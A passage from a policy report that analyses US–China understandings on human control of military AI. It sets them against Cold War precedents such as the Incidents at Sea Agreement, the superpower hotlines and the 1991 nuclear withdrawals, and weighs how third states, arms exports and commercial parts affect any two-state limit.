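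Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He proposes in the same collection that the two countries divide nuclear systems and possible crises into steps and identify the risks at each one. This would turn the promise into something officers could follow, but the two governments do not appear to have started the work. Eighteen months after Lima, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) still urged them to have experts work out what the promise meant in practice.

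### From Busan to Washington

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and both governments said they would pursue cooperation on AI. According to CNAS, China raised the subject, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks had followed by early May 2026. The two countries' defence ministers agreed in November 2025 to set up military channels.

Neither country supported a new declaration on responsible military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But the Chinese delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the conference.

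Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations. That setting helps explain why Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has become the main American spokesman on the subject, and it means the dialogue began among officials who do not command weapons.

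Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China published a list of eight results, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. The seventh was an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a separate sentence, China said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". During the visit, Xi urged leaders to keep AI under human control, but the list included no promise to do so.

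The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in small ways. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China called it an AI dialogue and scheduled the exchange "in November 2026". Trump prefers the name "super intelligence" for AI in general, although many researchers use the word only for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

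A promise about superintelligence ("SI") might not cover weapons such as the radar-hunting Harpy, which few people would call superintelligent.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 11 November Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Six days later, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the talks had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have treated the leaders' meeting that month as enough.

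### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned that regulation could hold back innovation. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That principle could include weapons but is not specific to them.

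The specific claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

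These descriptions would limit very different things. The table compares the broadest with the narrowest.

| Case | A human is involved in any military decision | A human is involved in launching any major operation |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's guns automatically shoot down a missile | Forbidden, unless switching the guns on counts as involvement | Permitted |
| A drone chooses one tank to attack | Forbidden, unless launching the drone counts | Permitted |
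| An uncrewed boat fires first on a rival's patrol in peacetime | Forbidden, unless sending the boat out counts | Permitted, unless one shot counts as a major operation |
| A commander launches 200 drones, which choose their own targets | Forbidden, unless the commander's order counts | Permitted |
| An officer approves a target proposed by software after 20 seconds | Permitted | Permitted |
| Software orders a missile campaign by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

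The broad version could forbid most autonomous weapons. The narrow version forbids only the last case, which no country is known to be planning. It also does not cover the uncrewed boat, even though a limit on firing first in peacetime has the best prospects and could do the most good, because an incident can start a war without being a major operation.

The meaning of both versions depends on whether being "involved" requires a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or only someone who activated the weapon earlier. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an article with contributions from American and Chinese experts, Sun warns that the human role in supposedly supervised systems is often little more than formal approval. He argues that states should be able to show that human control is real.

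Bessent probably meant the narrow version. He used the word "major" each time he explained the agreement, and the broad version would conflict with weapons the United States already owns. But he was speaking in a television interview and does not run the armed forces, so his exact wording carries less weight than a treaty's would.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Xi may still have agreed to it, since leaders often reach private understandings and China's general call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described. However, China has not publicly confirmed either of Bessent's versions, so it has made no specific promise that others could hold it to.

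### What a usable agreement would add

Even a published version of Bessent's sentence would give officers little guidance, because they would still need to know what makes an operation "major". A limit based on size might cover attacks with more than fifty weapons, while one based on the target might cover any attack on the other side's territory, ships or aircraft. The limit based on the target would be better at preventing an accidental war, since one missile can sink a destroyer.

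The agreement would also have to specify whether it applied during a war and whether it covered cyberattacks. CNAS asks what would happen if an AI system attacked the wrong computer network, or if one country's autonomous vessel collided with the other's. Either incident could cause a crisis without clearly being a major military operation.

The United States and China will need time to develop shared definitions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the two teams decided to write parallel American and Chinese glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. They published the first terms in August 2024 and added nine more in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Experts who know each other well have needed years to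 explain their terms, so negotiators cannot assume that both governments mean the same thing by "human control".

Neither government has offered a way to check compliance with the Shenzhen understanding or said what would happen if one of them broke it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither had explained how the understanding would work. The new channel for AI incidents might help address a suspected violation, but according to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

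In a contribution to Sisson's article, Colin Kahl, who oversaw Pentagon policy under Biden, suggested that the two countries promise human control during peacetime and routine encounters between their forces, such as when aircraft intercept each other or one ship follows another. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons. Kahl's proposal specifies the situation, the act and what the human must do, all of which Bessent's account leaves unclear.

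Kahl's rule would still need an exception for ships under missile attack. It would not limit autonomous weapons in war or solve the problem of proving afterwards who ordered a shot. But officers on both sides could understand it without first agreeing on what counts as superintelligence.

### What each side already allows

Directive 3000.09 allows weapons to choose their own targets, usually after senior review. If the broad version of the Shenzhen understanding meant that a person must approve every attack, the Pentagon would have to rewrite the directive. The narrow version would require no change, because an American commander would order any major operation anyway. The directive is apparently overdue for an update, which would be an obvious place to write the new promise into policy.

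The United States also promotes a political declaration on responsible military AI, which it launched in 2023. CNAS counts 54 other countries as supporters, not including China. The declaration calls for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or give anyone the power to inspect them.

China's public position sounds stricter. According to Qi, China has repeatedly said that military AI should remain safe, reliable and under human control, and that major powers have a special duty to be careful. It set out these views in a position paper on regulating military AI and in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It also says it does not want an arms race.

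China's detailed positions are less demanding. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. China's 2022 proposal then defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. A ban on use alone would let both sides develop the weapons, so either could be ready to break it within hours. Such a ban is still defensible, because much of the underlying technology is civilian and inspectors could not easily distinguish civilian from military development.

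China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as new areas that need international rules. According to Qi, China uses the paper to call on all countries, especially major powers, to help write those rules by broad consensus. This position gives Beijing a reason to support human control at the UN, but the paper does not specify what the Chinese army may automate. China does not appear to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09.

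Xi has told the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", China's term for using AI throughout the military, and wants their modernisation largely complete by 2035. Many uses of AI, such as planning supplies, would be compatible with strict human control over attacks. Outsiders know much less about what a Chinese commander may leave to software than about the American rules, so it is hard to judge how much China would give up under either version of the understanding.

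### Reasons for distrust

American sceptics can point to a 2015 agreement between Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In 2018 a senior National Security Agency official accused China of going well beyond what the agreement allowed, which China denied. CNAS treats China's record on the 2015 deal as a reason for vigilance. The precedent is worrying because that promise, like the one in Shenzhen, rested on the word of two leaders, without inspections.

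The sceptics also fear that an agreement would restrict the United States more than China. CNAS replies that American diplomats can speak with confidence because their country has an established policy. This is a good reason to talk, but it does not fully answer the objection. An unverified promise could still constrain the United States more, because Congress, auditors and journalists might expose an American violation, while Chinese commanders face much less outside scrutiny.

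China's complaints begin with technology. Xiao, a Tsinghua researcher who contributed to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, cites American export controls, limits on investment, the blacklisting of Chinese companies and official talk of "winning the AI race". Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the interview where he described the agreement, Bessent also said American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States wanted mutual restraint or just to slow China down.

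China has a more serious worry about its nuclear forces, which are much smaller than America's. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used to retaliate. The weaker side might then feel that it had to use its weapons before it lost them. Human control would not remove this danger, because an American president could keep every promise made in Lima and Shenzhen and still personally order an attack on missiles that software had located.

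This may be why China prefers to connect nuclear risk with other promises, such as never using nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise for decades, while the United States has refused to. Kahl suggests a smaller step, an agreement not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. That would address one Chinese fear more directly than a rule about who gives the launch order, though neither side could easily check that the other was complying.

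### An empty promise or a first step

There is a strong case that the promises are empty. In Lima, the two leaders ruled out something that neither was about to do. In Shenzhen, they may have ruled out another unlikely event, a major operation that no human launches. No known weapons programme has changed because of either promise, and both countries are still automating their armed forces.

An unclear promise could even make a crisis worse. Suppose an American drone fires on a Chinese boat by mistake. China might believe the agreement covered any military decision and call the attack a violation, while the United States insisted that it covered only major operations. Both governments could be sincere, and they would be arguing about a television interview during a naval standoff.

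There is also a fair case that the promise is a first step. Sullivan called human control over nuclear weapons "a good place to start", and negotiators often begin with commitments that require them to give up the least. The subject has stayed on the agenda through a change of American president, and if Bessent's account is right, the promise now covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, saw the September plans for military talks and crisis management as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

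American and Chinese experts disagree about what to do next. CNAS considers military AI the most manageable part of the AI agenda, because both countries want to avoid accidental escalation. It wants talks to include conventional weapons. Sun would rather deepen existing principles than rush into substantive military talks, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks. He suggests extending the nuclear promise to other weapons important to deterrence, but would initially let unofficial experts define them. If Chinese officials share his caution, the Shenzhen understanding could remain a general principle for years.

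The optimistic reading would be much more convincing if both governments published the same sentence about conventional weapons, as they did about nuclear weapons in 2024. According to CNAS, the nuclear sentence took a year of difficult diplomacy, even though it required neither side to give up anything it wanted.

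## What can rivals do without agreeing a limit?

Washington and Beijing could take years to agree on one sentence about conventional weapons, and their forces will keep meeting at sea in the meantime. Rivals can still agree on how their forces should behave when they meet, arrange to talk when something goes wrong, or hold back on their own and see whether the other side follows. These steps may give each side less reason to automate, though they don't limit how much it can.

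### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making low passes near the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing everyone aboard. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) cites this crash as one of the events that led the two governments to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

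Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other and signal their manoeuvres. A ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement sets no minimum distance and, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, does not directly affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

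Complaints about incidents at sea between the United States and Russia go through naval officers instead of diplomats. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American forces, requires a detailed written report within 15 working days and recommends video as the most convincing evidence. The U.S. Navy can raise an incident with the Russian naval attaché soon after it happens, and the two navies discuss the details at a yearly review.

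The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of six violations in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing a Soviet exercise. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser argued that it was the proper place to complain, and the Americans went to Moscow two weeks later. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviets had stopped some kinds of harassment after Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

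Incidents reportedly fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. But the agreement may not be the only cause. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, point out that incidents had already dropped in late 1968 and 1969, then risen again in 1970. Relations were also improving by 1972, and both governments had come to fear that a clash at sea could escalate.

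The agreement's record after relations soured is better evidence that it helped. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the Americans searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American fleet commander as saying that the Soviets stopped after a complaint under the agreement. The agreement was less useful when the two sides disagreed about where ships were allowed to go. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in coastal waters that the agreement did not cover.

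### Two uncrewed ships meet

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. Like a rule about distance, it would cover behaviour that the other side can see. Navies would tell each other about autonomous vehicles they planned to send into disputed areas, and officers would have a line for asking about strange behaviour. They also suggested a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous vehicle fires only if fired on. Lights, paint or radio signals could show how autonomous a vehicle is, and some areas could be closed to these vehicles.

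Suppose two armed, uncrewed ships, one American and one Chinese, approach each other head-on at night. Each is doing 20 knots, so the gap closes at 74 kilometres an hour. The distances in the table are invented.

| Distance apart | Time to collision | What each ship must do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 16 minutes | Alert its control centre, and broadcast its nationality, that it has no crew, and whether an operator is in contact |
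| 10 km | 8 minutes | Signal a turn to the right and keep its weapons pointed away; if no operator is in contact, leave the area |
| 2 km | About 1.5 minutes | Come no closer |

Navies could add signals for uncrewed ships to an existing code. American and Russian crews already have a special table of signals for encounters with each other, and other navies could adopt a similar table with entries for "no crew aboard" and "no contact with operator". A navy could program its ship to report falsely that it has an operator, but it would then find it harder to blame a malfunction for whatever the ship did next. Horowitz and Scharre warn that the other side might trust a signal but misunderstand it, which could be as dangerous as having no signal.

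An uncrewed ship has no captain aboard to hold responsible, so each navy could name a responsible officer ashore for every such ship, and each government could accept responsibility for everything its ships do, including malfunctions. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed ship may not count as one. But *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* (Zlomek, 2021) says that the American-Chinese rules of 2014 also cover other vessels that the armed forces own or exclusively control. Most uncrewed naval ships probably fall under those rules already.

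Suppose the Chinese ship turns left by mistake and the two collide. The agreement should specify that a collision is not an attack, so neither ship may fire. The two control centres would speak within minutes. Each side would have a day to tow its own ship away without interference. This provision is worth including because a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines in December 2016 and kept it for five days. Both sides would then exchange radar tracks and video within 15 working days, and the one whose ship broke the rules would pay for the damage.

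In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring the drone down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, the Pentagon released video, and neither side fired. This restraint is encouraging, but people were flying both aircraft, and the MQ-9 was not programmed to defend itself.

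Rules that cover drones do not always protect them. A 2015 American-Russian memorandum on flights over Syria covered drones and required a "safe distance", which the Pentagon declined to define publicly, according to Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*. But in July 2023 a Russian fighter dropped flares on an MQ-9 drone over Syria and damaged its propeller.

A shoot-second posture would not prevent every accidental fight. If the American ship's software mistakes a signal flare for a missile launch, the ship will fire first, even though it is following its instructions to fire only if fired upon. A rule that only a person may order the first shot would be safer, but it would be a limit on autonomy, and the two sides have so far failed to put one in writing.

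Even without a limit on autonomy, a rule keeping rivals' boats 20 kilometres apart would give an officer time to check whether an approaching boat was a threat before it arrived. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 67 seconds. Rules of behaviour such as this therefore reduce the pressure to automate defences against boats more than against missiles.

### The American-Chinese rules of 2014

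In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American patrol aircraft, wingtip to wingtip, then rolled over the top of it. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, this near miss hastened two memoranda between the countries that November, one on behaviour during encounters and one on notifying each other of major military activities. The two defence ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015.

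The 2014 rules mostly restated international rules that both countries had already accepted. They are voluntary and contain no penalties, and the two sides keep their discussions of incidents confidential. The air rules apply "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) pointed out. A pilot with orders to drive away a surveillance aircraft could reasonably conclude that the rules do not apply to him.

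Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. American officials reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, although the rules had not changed. How often such intercepts happen seems to depend more on China's political decisions than on the rules.

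Redden and Saunders had explained why in 2012. China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and makes it risky in the hope that the Americans will stop. Soviet leaders had more reason to limit harassment in 1972, because their own ships had begun to watch the American coast and were just as vulnerable to it. Pedrozo opposed an American-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly because most of the harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which the agreement would not cover.

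Uncrewed boats would suit this kind of pressure, since a state could risk a collision without endangering its own sailors. An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems would prevent accidents between navies that both wanted to avoid them, but it would do much less against a navy that wanted to create risk.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israel attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

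American calls to China have often gone unanswered. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach senior officials in Beijing. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, the White House's senior official for Asia, said hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

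China's refusals to answer are partly political, because Chinese officials have long suspected that reliable crisis channels would encourage American forces to operate closer to China. The AI incident channel and military memorandum planned in 2026 could meet the same resistance unless both governments decide in advance who must answer, and how soon.

A phone call between rivals can keep an isolated exchange of fire from drawing in other ships, though it cannot stop an exchange that lasts five seconds. A call is especially useful if the line connects the officers who control the machines, because a defence minister would first have to find out what had happened.

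Notifications explain an activity before a rival sees it. China notified the United States shortly before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Similarly, a navy could announce that two hundred drones would practise a coordinated attack on Tuesday, so that a rival would not mistake the exercise for a real attack. The warning has to reach the people watching the sensors. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Automated defences would also need the warning in a form their software could use.

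Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could also publish how they test military AI, or agree on testing standards, without revealing what particular weapons can do. This would address the worry that competition leads armed forces to skip tests, but it could also help a rival build better weapons. That risk seems worth taking for software that prevents accidental firing, since each side is safer if the other's software works. It seems less worthwhile for software that finds targets, because better testing would make the rival's attacks more effective.

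### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

States can also limit their weapons without negotiating. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range, ground-launched nuclear missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them for Russia in January 1992.

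By some estimates, the two sides withdrew as many as 17,000 weapons. No inspector verified any of this, and the two governments never agreed on how many weapons they had started with. American officials later accepted that Russia had done much of what it promised but accused it of keeping some nuclear weapons for its ground forces. Russia replied that its steps had been goodwill gestures, not obligations.

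Several conditions made the 1991 initiatives easier. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved that July, so short-range weapons in Europe had lost much of their purpose. Both governments also feared losing control of nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The episode is good evidence that matched steps can work much faster than a treaty when each side wants to get rid of the weapons anyway, but weak evidence that a state would give up a capability it valued.

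Either navy could take a comparable step by withdrawing its armed uncrewed boats from a disputed strait and inviting the other to follow. The other navy could watch the boats leave by satellite. A navy could also announce that its software would no longer choose targets in peacetime, but it could secretly reverse that change in minutes, whereas rebuilding thousands of nuclear artillery shells would take years.

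### Making a promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. The concern is that a rival who feared this might attack first to prevent the United States from gaining such a lead.

A state ties its hands by making a promise that would hurt it to break, such as a public one. It incurs a sunk cost if it gives up something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. It could also leave a deposit with a third party that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. The strongest signal is to remove the option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

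The next table compares these signals using invented values. An aggressive state gains 10 from breaking the promise if doing so brings lasting dominance, or 3 if it brings a brief lead in drones.

| Signal | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it for dominance | Value of breaking it for a drone lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise alone | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Spending 4 to show goodwill | −4 | 6 | −1 |
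| Staking a reputation worth 4 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Leaving a deposit of 12 | 0 | −2 | −9 |
| Removing the option | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Spending 4 beforehand does not change the state's choice, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps its word, and it still gains by breaking it. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are a poor signal, since an aggressive state would gladly pay them to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A state that would lose a reputation worth 4 by breaking its word would still break it for a gain of 10, but not for a gain of 3.

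Public promises should therefore work better for autonomy than for an overwhelming AI lead. A state that broke a promise about drones would still need allies and trading partners, and its rivals could still retaliate, while a dominant state might no longer care about either. But if leaders thought a brief lead in drones would win a war over Taiwan, the prize would be much larger than 3, and promises about autonomy would lose the advantage of smaller stakes.

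Patell and Guest also worry that a state's intentions may change, and this problem applies almost equally to promises about drones. They suggest updating Directive 3000.09 as one signal of restraint, but warn that a rival might read the update as evidence of new American capabilities. Congress could make a promise harder to discard by putting it into law. China has no independent legislature that could do the same, so Beijing might have to rely more on visible steps.

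Removing the option is difficult in both cases. Patell and Guest discuss weapons physically unable to fire except in response to an attack, but they consider the idea highly speculative. A drone with no seeker is a much simpler example, because it cannot find its own target. However, the rival would still have to believe that the state had no other drones hidden.

### Do these steps lead to limits?

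The best example of notifications leading to limits comes from Europe. In 1975 the two Cold War blocs and Europe's neutral states agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops. They added on-site inspections in 1986, and in 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. The earlier measures gave them experience with inspections, but Gorbachev's decision to seek large cuts probably mattered more.

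Unilateral restraint has also led to a treaty. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if others also refrained, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a ban on such tests. But an earlier informal pause had ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Other measures have lasted for decades without producing limits. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union became a model for Soviet agreements with other NATO members and for a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities on land. None of these agreements limited navies. No treaty on tactical nuclear weapons followed the withdrawals of 1991. The United States and China signed their first agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998 and have added several more, but they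 have never negotiated a limit on each other's weapons.

This record suggests that such measures help governments agree a limit they already want, but rarely persuade reluctant governments to want one. They could even delay a limit. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague code of conduct might weaken momentum towards broader cooperation. Governments could also point to a hotline as proof that they were dealing with the problem.

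If the two sides later wanted a limit, detailed incident reports would be more useful than a hotline, which produces little that inspectors could use. Reports that included operators' orders and the ship's own records would give both navies practice in showing who had fired and why. The navies would need the same evidence to check a rule that only a person may order the first shot.

Rules of behaviour can save lives even if rivals never agree a limit. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border, and at least 24 soldiers died. Agreements between the two countries restricted firearms near the border, and Horowitz and Scharre think the resulting norms probably reduced the death toll. The soldiers could decide during the fight not to shoot, but an autonomous weapon would hold its fire only if someone had programmed it to.

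## Would a two-state agreement survive other states, companies and voters?

A rule that only a person may order the first shot could bind the American and Chinese navies, but it would bind nobody else. Other states can buy or build autonomous weapons, private companies write much of the software, and American voters choose the politicians who would have to keep the agreement.

### Two parties or 128

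The simplest argument for a two-state agreement is that only two governments have to accept it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a text. If each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, two states would both accept it 98 percent of the time, but all 128 would do so only 28 percent of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the gap is probably smaller.

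Two powerful rivals can also set an example for other states, though their backing doesn't guarantee a treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature the following July, and almost every state eventually joined, although China and France waited until 1992 and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. In 1979 the two superpowers jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but no treaty followed.

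The superpowers also had more control over the spread of nuclear weapons than the United States and China have over autonomy. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few states could produce in 1967, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets needs a camera, a small computer and software.

### Other enemies

Neither country arms only against the other. The United States also plans for wars with Russia, North Korea and Iran, and China has a disputed border with India. The earlier model of restraint can include this. Suppose autonomous weapons are worth an extra b per month against other enemies, whatever the main rival does. A state gets the extra value whenever it automates, so T and P both rise by b while R stays the same. The condition for restraint becomes:

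> dᵏ ≥ (T + b − R)/(T − P)

The table uses the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and assumes each side takes four months to discover cheating.

| Value against other enemies (b) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | Average life the relationship must have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 6 months |
| 1 | 0.93 | 14 months |
| 1.8 | 0.99 | 6.5 years |
| 2 or more | None | No agreement is stable |

Once b reaches 2, the state is at least as well off when both sides automate as when both hold back, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it from automating. Better inspections would not help.

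Europe's recent experience with landmines fits this result. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They wanted mines for their own borders after Russia, which had never joined the treaty, invaded Ukraine. They had no dispute with the treaty's other members.

Negotiators could reduce b by limiting only what American and Chinese forces do near each other. The United States could then use autonomous drones against Iran without breaking the agreement. But the same drones would be available for a war with China, so breakout would take only as long as moving them to the Pacific.

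The two states could also copy a clause from the London naval treaty of 1930. If construction by a state outside the treaty's limits threatened a party's security, that party could exceed its own limits after notifying the others, who could then build more in proportion. This is better than a sudden withdrawal, but it suited warships because they took years to build. For software, the clause would need a waiting period, such as 90 days, and a government that felt threatened might not wait.

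This problem is much smaller for a rule about the first shot in peacetime. Keeping an officer in charge of boats near Chinese warships would put the United States at almost no disadvantage in a war with North Korea, so b is close to zero.

### Weapons already on the market

Israel has exported the radar-seeking Harpy since the 1990s, and several other countries now sell similar weapons. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their programming let them attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack. Still, if the panel was right about the programming, this capability had reached Libya's civil war, in one of the world's poorer arms markets, by 2020.

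Russia and Ukraine have since put machine guidance into mass production. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The kits only steer a drone to a target that a pilot has picked, but their hardware could later run more autonomous software.

Russia's V2U drone shows how hard it would be for Washington and Beijing to keep the technology to themselves. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the drone uses a Chinese-made minicomputer fitted with an American Nvidia module. Neither government would have needed to approve the sale, because both parts are ordinary commercial goods.

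Moscow and Kyiv have little reason to accept a limit while they are fighting, especially when jamming makes self-guiding drones so useful. Their arms makers will also want customers, and President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in September 2025 that Ukraine would begin controlled exports of some weapons. In March 2025, North Korea's state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones that used AI.

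The United States and China could add a promise not to transfer autonomous weapons to others, as the nuclear powers did for nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would be the hardest case. In 2024 the United States approved the sale of about a thousand small attack drones to the island. China would suspect the United States of using Taiwan to keep weapons it had promised to give up, and the United States would accuse China of the same if Chinese drones appeared in Russia or North Korea.

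A third state could also cause fighting between two states that are both complying. If an unmarked uncrewed boat fired on a Chinese destroyer near Taiwan, China would have to decide whether the boat was American, Taiwanese or somebody else's. Sealed records could help the United States show that none of its declared boats had fired, but could not identify the attacker.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars, but they still keep some agreements with each other. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after four days of fighting. The agreement protects facilities that both sides badly want protected, requires little from either and contains no inspections.

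Their other agreements cover particular machines and activities. A 1991 agreement requires combat aircraft to stay at least ten kilometres from the other side's airspace, but its list of aircraft does not mention drones. In 2005 the two countries agreed to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests.

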